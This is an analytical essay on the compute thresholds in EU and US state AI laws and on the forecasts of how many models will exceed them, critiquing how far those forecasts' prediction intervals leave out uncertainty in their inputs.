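# Unmodelled uncertainty in the compute forecasts behind AI regulatory thresholds

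## Compute thresholds and the forecasts that accompany them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation specified in an AI law. The law applies to any model trained with more than that amount, and usually to the company that trained it. The European Union and three US states now have compute thresholds in statute. These thresholds stay fixed until amended, but the computation used to train the largest models has multiplied every year for more than a decade, so a threshold that covers a handful of models in its first year may cover dozens a few years later. Forecasts of compute growth estimate when models will cross a given threshold and how many will do so.

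These forecasts normally give a central figure and a range, which tends to reflect how well a trend fits past data. Hardware prices, chip supply, investment and government policy also affect compute growth, but forecasters often hold them fixed, allow them a narrow spread or move them to separate scenarios. The uncertainty about when models will reach a legal threshold can therefore be wider than the published range, by an unstated amount.

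### Training compute and its use as a filter

A computer trains a model by processing a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of this work currently consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions, multiplications and similar operations on numbers stored with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in the training process, as distinct from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Its example is the Nvidia A100, an AI processor with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and reaching 10^26 FLOP about 530,000.

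Quantities this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute since 2010 at about four times a year, or 0.6 OOM. At that pace, frontier training compute grows by one OOM, the gap between the European threshold and the American ones, in about twenty months.

A regulator that wants to examine the riskiest models closely must first identify them, preferably before release. Capabilities and user numbers are the measures closest to risk, but nobody can measure them before a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute from its own plans before the run starts. Compute also tracks capability through scaling laws, which are empirical relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction error. It tracks cost too, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler add that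 outsiders such as cloud providers could check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives much the same reasons. Heim is an author of both works, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate authors would be.

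Both works recommend compute only as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against trying to make it track a particular level of capability over time. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so a model under the threshold next year may match one above it today. They also point out that capability gains used to come mainly from pre-training, the long initial run on bulk data, but now also come from computation a model does while answering and from data generated by other models. Heim and Koessler cite an earlier critic, Hooker, who doubted that compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. They answer that the link between compute and risk may weaken gradually, and that regulators should update the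 threshold as it does. This is reasonable, but it makes the filter depend on regulators updating the threshold in time.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The lower threshold is in Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. As Erben and colleagues set out, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Article 51(3) provides for updating the threshold as technology develops. The providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of general-purpose models faced no fines for the first year.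 The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that includes the 2026 amendments, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

In the United States, the compute thresholds are in state law and are set at 10^26 operations, the figure used in a 2023 federal executive order that was later revoked. The first came from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according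 to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer, defined as one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

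California's count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. A forecast based only on pre-training compute will therefore understate the legally relevant figure, and the gap will widen if developers put a larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning.

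New York has adopted the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act close to the Californian model. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's 10^26 definition and $500 million tier almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it imposes no duties. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it.

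Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, developers must also keep a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement no other state imposes. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The thresholds to watch in forecasting are therefore 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

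### Crossing dates and binding dates

The crossing date is the day a model first exceeds a threshold or, in forecasts of how many models will exceed it, the day the tenth or hundredth model does. The binding date is the day the threshold starts to impose enforceable duties on someone. For that to happen, a model must have crossed the threshold and the law must be in force, and either can happen first.

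The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, noted in October 2025, some months before California's duties began, that outside analysts already put a few models above 10^26 FLOP. For the developers of those models, the binding date depended on the legislative calendar and not on any forecast of compute. In Europe, the power to enforce the duties arrived a year after the duties themselves, so on the strict definition the binding date is August 2026 for a model above the threshold that came onto the market during that year, and August 2027 for one that was on the market before the duties began. Forecasts matter for the companies and models that come later. A developer that first passes 10^26 FLOP in 2029 will come under all three state laws because of that crossing, if the laws have not changed by then.

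Some details of the statutes make the two dates differ again. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a person who has started training a model and intends to exceed 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty starts on the later of 1 January 2028 and 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Most of California's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and a revenue test, so the number of companies covered cannot be read directly from a forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

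### Who needs the forecasts

The most immediate use of the forecasts is to estimate how many companies will be covered. In New York, large frontier developers pay the new office's running costs in pro rata shares, so the number of covered companies affects each one's bill. California asks every large frontier developer for a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, five developers would send 20 summaries a year and twenty would send 80, so the agency needs some idea of how many to expect when it recruits people able to read them.

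Forecasts also affect when to revise a threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions, so that "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier. The department cannot change the threshold itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of that power among the concessions to opponents. Any change now has to pass through the Legislature, so the department has to look further ahead than an agency that could make the change itself. New York's office must include any recommended updates in yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do so from 2029. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) counts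 the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

Heim and Koessler expect that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover companies with fewer resources, for which compliance is a heavier burden. The California Legislature took some account of this by requiring the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, how far a company can tell before it starts training a model whether the law will cover it.

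### The arithmetic of the largest run

Four quantities determine how much computation a training run performs:

compute of the largest run = hardware spending × price-performance × utilisation × duration

Hardware spending is the purchase value of the processors that the run uses. It is smaller than the developer's whole budget and differs from the cost of renting the same machines for a few months. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. Utilisation is the fraction of the processors' top speed that the run achieves, which is below 100% because processors spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Duration is the length of the run in seconds. Multiplying these four quantities gives the run's compute in FLOP. Where a law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the legal total is the sum of the products for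 each stage.

In an example with invented round numbers, a developer uses $1 billion of hardware that delivers 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, for a peak speed of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the training run achieves 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it uses about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the US threshold of 10^26.

Growth works in the same way. Suppose that in one year spending grows 2.5 times, price-performance 1.4 times and duration 1.2 times, while utilisation stays the same. Compute then grows by the product of these factors, and the logarithm of its growth is the sum of theirs:

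2.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 1 = 4.2

0.40 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0 ≈ 0.62 OOM

The second line shows how much each input contributes. Spending accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth in this example, so a mistake about spending would distort the forecast most. At 0.62 OOM a year, the largest run grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in 1.6 years. Sustained growth has to come from spending and price-performance, because the other two inputs cannot keep rising for long. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a run that lengthened by a factor of 1.2 every year would go from 100 days to about 620 in a decade.

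The identity holds by definition, so all of the uncertainty comes from the four quantities on its right-hand side.

### Kinds of error in a forecast

Many forecasts extrapolate compute directly instead of projecting its inputs separately. A forecaster plots the compute of past models against their release dates, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and fits a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Because the data are limited, a different sample of models would have given a slightly different slope. This is parameter error, and its effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. If the slope is wrong by 0.05 OOM a year, the forecast is off by 0.25 OOM, a factor of 1.8, after five years. Even if the slope were exactly right, individual models would lie above or below the line because developers differ in what they choose to build and can afford. This scatter is residual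 error, and it is about as large five years ahead as one year ahead, provided developers continue to differ to the same degree.

A prediction interval combines errors like these into a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are sound, about nine in ten outcomes will fall inside them.

An exogenous input is a quantity that affects a model's forecast but that the model takes as given. Spending growth was one in the worked example, with an assumed value of 2.5. If it were 1.5 instead, compute would grow by 2.5 times a year rather than 4.2, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 years rather than 1.6. An interval built only from parameter and residual error would be no wider for this possibility, because the calculation never treated spending growth as uncertain. Extrapolating a straight line has the same weakness, though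 it is harder to see. The line doesn't include prices or budgets explicitly, but its slope reflects how they changed during the sample years, and extending it assumes those trends will continue.

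## How two forecasts of model counts are built and tested

### The trend line

Two detailed forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will exceed the legal thresholds. Both use data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models with estimates of their training compute. Epoch AI wrote one of the forecasts and also publishes a straight-line trend in compute. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

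Over four years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 256, while growth of 6x a year multiplies it by about 1,300. The gap is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a year of growth at the central rate.

Epoch AI also fitted a line to 428 notable models published since 2010 and estimated that compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, cost a lot to train, has many users, set a benchmark record or is historically important. The interval comes from the standard error of the slope, so it covers only parameter error. Publication date explains 60% of the variance in the logarithm of compute, and the other 40% is scatter around the line. Because the interval leaves out that scatter, it would be far too narrow as a prediction interval for a single model.

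The choice of models and years can matter more than the standard error. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted the line to several groups of models. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, it grew 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x), although growth in that group seemed to slow to about 4.2x after 2018. Epoch summarised the growth rate as 4x to 5x a year. When it repeated the analysis using only data up to June 2020, it got 3.2x for notable models (2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x for the top ten (5.9x to 8.0x). The 4x to 5x summary falls between those two intervals, so a forecaster who used either group in 2020 would have published a narrow range that missed it.

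Using only recent data avoids mixing different periods but leaves few models to fit. For notable models since February 2022, the same analysis gave growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. The long series gives a narrow interval only if growth today is assumed to come from the same process as growth in the early 2010s, when experiments may have been small relative to the hardware available. Extrapolating from GPT-3 in May 2020 at 4x to 5x a year gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of December 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. This match offers some reassurance, but Epoch AI chose those rates with Gemini Ultra already in the data.

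### From total compute to a number of models

A trend in the largest runs can date the first crossing of a threshold, but the number of models that follow depends on how many developers train near the frontier and how large their other models are. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, work down from the total amount of AI computation in the world. They fitted their model to 296 entries in the Epoch database from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because its records were still incomplete. The forecast for each year has five steps:

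1. Total compute for AI work of all kinds grows by a median of 4.1x a year.
2. Training of released models takes 40% of that total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. The largest run of the year takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the training compute. The model draws this share from a lognormal distribution, which favours the lower part of the range.
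4. A formula divides the training compute among models of different sizes. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, the share of compute going to models of size m or smaller is m^k. The exponent k, which they call the allocation gradient, is a random draw between 0.9 and 1.1.
5. The program draws individual models at random within each band of sizes until they use up the compute for that band, and then counts how many exceed each threshold.

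In 2023, for example, training compute in the database came to 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest run, Gemini Ultra, accounted for 37% of it. With k at 1, models within one OOM of the largest get 90% of the compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A typical model in that band, halfway between its limits on a logarithmic scale, uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the compute is enough for about eight models, compared with the 11 in that band in the database.

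The share taken by the largest run strongly affects the count. If that share is small, the largest run is small too, and the same total is spread over many more models. In an example from Kumar and Manning, a share of 5% leads to about 56 models in each tenfold band of sizes, while a share of 50% leads to about 5.

When k is 1, each band also holds the same number of models, because a band of models one tenth the size gets one tenth of the compute. The median forecast has 14 to 16 new models a year within one OOM of the largest. The number of new models above a fixed threshold is therefore roughly 15 times the distance, in OOM, from the threshold up to the largest run. That distance grows by a similar amount each year as the largest run gets larger. Each year therefore adds more models than the last, but the total grows more slowly than an exponential would.

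Across 1,000 runs, the 90% interval for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165. Above 10^26 FLOP, it was 45 to 148, with a median of 81. These are cumulative counts of released models. The number under supervision will differ because some models will be sold only in China or other places where the laws don't apply, and the laws may also apply to companies that modify existing models.

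### The growth input

The 4.1x in the first step is a blend of two estimates that disagree. Training compute in the database grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, and Kumar and Manning apply that rate to all AI computation by assuming that the split between training and other uses stayed roughly constant. The other estimate, 3.4x, comes from a model of chip supply and use by Romeo Dean. They give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they describe as subjective:

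0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

To represent uncertainty, they add normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ninety per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so the 90% range for annual growth is 4.1 ± 0.8, or about 3.3x to 4.9x.

That range excludes the historical rate that went into it. A growth rate of 6.3x is 4.4 standard deviations above the centre, and the simulation would draw one that high less than once in 100,000 tries. If the weights are read as the probability that each estimate is right, 6.3x has a one in four chance and the standard deviation is about 1.26, two and a half times the value used. One estimate is past growth in the training compute of recorded models and the other is projected growth in all AI computation, so the gap between them reflects real disagreement about how fast compute will grow,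 which averaging does not remove. Averaging would justify a narrower range if the two were noisy measurements of the same quantity, because some of the error would then cancel.

Over four years, growth of 3.4x a year multiplies total compute by about 134, and growth of 6.3x multiplies it by about 1,575, nearly 12 times as much. The noise term covers much less than this disagreement. If each simulation draws one growth rate and keeps it for four years, the top of the 90% range is 5 times the bottom. If it draws a new rate every year, high and low years partly cancel, and the top is a little over twice the bottom. Kumar and Manning do not state which method they used.

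They also tested other weights on the historical rate. With a weight of 10%, the 2028 median above 10^25 FLOP falls from 165 to 150. With a third it rises to 178, and with half to 195. The change is modest because the count depends on the number of OOM between threshold and frontier, and a large error in compute is a much smaller error in OOM. Growth matters more for thresholds nearer the frontier. Between the lowest and highest weights, the median rises by 30% at 10^25 FLOP, by nearly 60% at 10^26 (from 64 to 101) and by a factor of 2.7 at 10^27 (from 15 to 41). The narrow growth range therefore causes limited error in the count for the European threshold and more in the count for the American ones. None of these tests puts more than half the weight on 6.3x.

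Other inputs change the result more. The database misses many smaller models, so Kumar and Manning tried lower values of k as a possible correction, which alloc
ates more compute to models below the frontier. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, the median forecast for 2028 is 359 models above 10^25 FLOP, well above the main interval of 103 to 306. Replacing the lognormal distribution for the largest run's share with a uniform one lowers the median to 137.

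They also tested a much higher training share, 70% to 90%, but the paper reports the same numbers for that test as for another with k between 0.7 and 0.9. The numbers probably belong to the training-share test, because the 2024 count doubles, as it would if the training share doubled. If so, the higher share raises the 2028 median to 221.

### Working up from the largest run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute of the largest training run, using the identity in the previous section with utilisation counted as part of price-performance. It then samples as many models as it expects developers to publish, and uses the pattern of past years to set how far each falls below the largest run. The count covers only notable models, and products built on the same training run count as one model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

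The projection has six inputs, which it treats in two ways. Three have probability distributions and produce 80% intervals:

- Price-performance grows 1.3x a year in the median case, from an uncertain starting point that allows for utilisation between 20% and 60%.
- The largest run lasts 100 days at first. It either stays at that length or grows by up to 31% a year towards a ceiling of about nine months.
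- The spread of compute across models follows the historical distribution since 2010.

The other three inputs each have a single path within a scenario and change only from one scenario to another.

| Value in 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
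| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The three scenarios give about 10, 30 and 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. The shaded band around the median line does not show this eightfold range, because it covers only cases where investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier all follow their median paths.

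Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios "plausible extremes" and gives them no probabilities, so the range from 61 to 528 is not a prediction interval either. Judgement shaped the range in several places. Thirteen staff members forecast investment and the number of models near the frontier, and the chosen paths roughly match their averages. After checking electricity demand, the institute lowered its 2030 investment figures by a third in the median scenario (from about $300 billion) and by half in the aggressive one (from about $2 trillion). The conservative scenario pairs low investment with a highly concentrated industry because that gives the lowest count, though Epoch AI concedes that this pairing isn't necessarily likely.

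A sensitivity analysis varied one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest and recorded the effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the largest run matters most at first but hardly matters by 2030, when the frontier will have moved far beyond 10^26. The total number of models and the spread of compute across them matter throughout, and using the 2017 distribution instead of the 2010 one can change the count by a factor of two. Investment has a smaller but significant effect. Epoch AI calls hardware efficiency and training time unimportant because they have very little effect, which it reasons is due to their spanning a factor of 3 to 10 while investment spans a factor of about 300 in 2030.

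The figure of 300 does not match the scenarios, because $1 trillion is only 33 times $30 billion, and even the earlier draft's $2 trillion would be only 67 times as much. Investment still has the widest range, but it spans 1.5 OOM instead of 2.5, compared with 0.5 to 1 OOM for hardware efficiency and training time. The ranking also applies only to counts above 10^26 FLOP, a level that frontier models soon exceed. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative. That date depends on the size of the largest training run, so an input that hardly affects the 2030 count at 10^26 could still shift it.

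### What the intervals cover

The two forecasts split the problem differently, so the same outside influence can be inside one interval and missing from the other.

| Source of uncertainty | Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | Epoch AI, 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total AI compute | Partly included (3.3x to 4.9x a year) | Not an input |
| Investment in the largest run | Not a separate input | Left out; differs between scenarios |
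| Hardware price-performance | Not a separate input | Included |
| Duration of the largest run | Not a separate input | Included |
| Share of compute used for training | Left out; fixed for each year | Not an input |
| Largest run's share of training compute | Included (5% to 50%) | Not an input |
| Spread of compute across model sizes | Included (k from 0.9 to 1.1) | Included, from past data |
| Number of models near the largest run | Follows from other inputs | Left out; differs between scenarios |
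| Total number of models a year | Follows from other inputs | Left out; differs between scenarios |
| Models missing from the database | Left out | Left out |
| Errors in estimates of past compute | Left out | Left out |
| New regulation, war and other shocks | Left out | Left out |

Factors marked "not a separate input" in the table are still uncertain. The 4.1x growth rate in Kumar and Manning already includes assumptions about chip efficiency, chip production and spending, so a jump in hardware prices could affect their interval only through the noise term of ± 0.8. In the Epoch projection, a jump in prices would widen the interval but a collapse in investment would not. Both sets of intervals are therefore conditional forecasts, but they depend on different assumptions. Their widths are also not directly comparable, because an 80% interval is narrower than a 90% interval for the same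 distribution.

Models missing from the data could make both forecasts too low. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which only 84 were notable and had compute estimates. It warns that the true number of models above a threshold two to three OOM below the frontier could be four or more times its projection. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP three OOM below the largest run. They acknowledge that missing models probably make their medians too low, and suggest that using the full interval gives readers some protection, since the upper end may be closer to the true count. But the upper end already has to allow for fast growth and a small largest-run share. If it also has to make up for missing models, the chance that the true count exceeds it is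 more than 5%.

### Tests on past data

Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model by having it reproduce the number of AI models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in each year from 2020 to 2023. All 12 recorded counts fell inside the 90% intervals, as did 12 more counts of models within a set distance of the largest run. They call this considerable evidence that the intervals for 2025 to 2028 will also contain the actual counts.

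The test is weaker evidence than its result suggests, because it was not out of sample. The ranges for k and for the largest run's share came from the 2017 to 2023 record, which includes all the years tested. A model ought to reproduce the period its settings came from. Four of the 12 observations were also trivial, because no models were above the threshold and the interval ran from zero to zero. The other eight are cumulative counts from one database, so they tend to move together. Even if they were independent, intervals with a true coverage of 75% would capture all eight about one time in ten.

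The tested version also differs from the one that makes the forecast, because it uses a uniform distribution for the largest run's share instead of a lognormal one. Dean's 3.4x, which has most of the weight in the growth input, is a projection of growth after 2024, so no test on 2020 to 2023 can check it.

The year 2024 is closer to a real test because it was not in the fitted data. Kumar and Manning forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, with an interval of 18 to 27. They compare this with 24 on an Epoch AI list, which is within the interval. However, they had fixed the largest run of 2024 at the estimated compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so their model did not predict the frontier. The list also comes from a wider search than the notable-models data they used to fit the model. A later Epoch table of notable models has only 16 at or above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, which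 is below the interval.

Epoch AI's backtest has the advantage of being out of sample. The institute extended the trend in data up to a cutoff year, then compared the predicted number of new models in 2024 with the actual number at four high compute thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models with a 2022 cutoff and 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff, which predates GPT-3. By comparison, the table of notable models has 12 new entries at or above 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Errors of that size would be serious for an agency planning its staff, but they are not bad for a five-year forecast that began before the boom in large language models.

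However, this backtest did not test the full projection. It extended the overall trend in training compute instead of rebuilding it from investment, price-performance and duration, so it does not show how well those inputs can be forecast. It also measured average error, not the coverage of the 80% intervals. Testing coverage would require calculating an interval at each past cutoff and counting how many later outcomes fell inside. With a single target year, there would be few independent outcomes to count.

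### Forecasts and counts so far

The table below compares the forecasts. Epoch AI's figures are for the start of each year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

| End of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
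| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2029 | | | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

The forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026 but diverge after that. For the end of 2027, the Epoch median of about 80 is almost at the top of the other forecast's 90% interval. Since both start from the same database, the difference comes from how they model the future.

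Epoch AI's latest detailed counts are from 2025. By the middle of that year, it had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a broad search of company releases, leaderboards and download sites. That was already just over the forecast lower limit of 32 for the end of the year, with six months to go. Epoch's table of notable models, which runs to early September 2025, lists three above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch's median forecast of 10, although nearly four months remained and new models can take a while to enter the database.

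Part of this shortfall was probably real. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had found new ways to improve models after pre-training that gave better returns than a larger pre-training run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, which is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to exceed the European threshold but not the American ones, which fits the pattern in the counts. Neither forecast has an input for a change of training method. Epoch AI expected the pause in compute growth to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the compute budget. If so, the count above 10^26 FLOP may have caught up during 2026.

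The growth input looks better so far, on limited evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, close to the assumed 4.1x. But OpenAI is only one company and may have grown faster than the rest.

Undisclosed compute makes all these comparisons uncertain. Many developers no longer publish enough detail for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI infers the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, equal to about six months of growth at the frontier. The method does not work for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate and are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources. Another 22 models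 are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI cannot rule out that they exceed it. The mid-2025 count could therefore reasonably be anywhere from the mid-twenties to 55, a range that covers most of the forecast interval for the end of the year.

At 10^26 FLOP, a single estimate can change the result. Epoch AI's table puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold, while Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. The list also includes a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is missing from the table. Estimates for later models are mostly guesses. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, may have used 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4. That would be roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would bring the total for 2025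 well inside Kumar and Manning's interval.

There is even less evidence for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. This is in line with the 32 models that the median forecast adds during the year, but it is not a count. In a summary of findings from the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The summary may be out of date, since its figure for the largest data centre is less than half the figure on Epoch AI's November dashboard. If it is correct, the size of the largest known run did not grow for at least a year, when the 5x trend would have taken it to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth at the frontier paused, or larger runs took place and their developers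 did not publish enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

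## What a prediction interval omits when its inputs are assumed

Both forecasts above hold some inputs fixed, so their intervals omit any uncertainty from those inputs. For regression models, economists have had an exact formula for this omitted uncertainty since 1971. The formula applies to compute forecasts with little change, and it also shows when a forecaster can ignore an uncertain input without much harm.

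### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast holds only if the inputs take the values that the forecaster assumed. To use invented numbers, a forecast might say that if spending grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the largest training run of 2029 will use between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. An unconditional forecast does not assume a growth rate, so its interval must also cover faster and slower growth.

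Conditional forecasts help show where errors come from. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, tested econometric models in what they called the "unrealistic situation" where the forecaster knows the exact future values of the exogenous variables, so any remaining error had to come from the model. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* calls forecasts ex post if they use such later information and ex ante if they use only what was available at the time. If a model does well ex post and badly ex ante, the error comes from the forecasts of its inputs. Kumar and Manning's check on 2024 was partly ex post, since it took the size of that year's largest run as given.

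A conditional interval misleads readers who take it for an unconditional one. As the same chapter points out, intervals for scenario forecasts treat the inputs as known in advance, and the band around Epoch AI's median scenario does too. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, gives a similar warning about models that predict a quantity from its assumed drivers. The usual intervals for these models presuppose that the forecaster knows or can control the drivers' future values. Whether that is reasonable depends on who needs the forecast. A developer sets its own hardware budget, so a forecast conditional on that budget may be what it wants. A state agency controls neither budgets nor chip prices, so it needs an unconditional forecast.

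### The variance of a forecast with uncertain inputs

A regression predicts a quantity y from one or more inputs. With a single input x, the relationship is

y = bx + e

where b is a coefficient estimated from past data and e is the residual, the part of y that the input does not explain. To forecast y, the forecaster multiplies the estimate of b by a forecast of x. Both may be wrong. If the true coefficient is b + v and the input turns out to be x + u, the outcome is

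(b + v)(x + u) + e = bx + vx + bu + vu + e

The forecast was bx, so the forecast error is everything else:

e + vx + bu + vu

If e, v and u each average zero and are independent of one another, their contributions to the variance simply add up:

forecast variance = σ² + x²V + b²Ω + VΩ

Here σ² is the variance of the residual, V is the variance of the error in the coefficient, and Ω is the variance of the error in the input. With several inputs, b and x become lists of numbers, and V and Ω become tables (matrices) that also hold the covariances, which measure how far errors move together. The formula keeps its shape:

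forecast variance = σ² + x'Vx + b'Ωb + tr(VΩ)

The term x'Vx is parameter error. The term b'Ωb is input error, scaled by how strongly each input affects the result. The last term, the trace of VΩ, comes from the product of coefficient errors and input errors, and is usually small. For example, a coefficient of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, applied to an input whose error has a standard deviation of 0.45, gives 0.2025 for the input term and only 0.002 for the last term.

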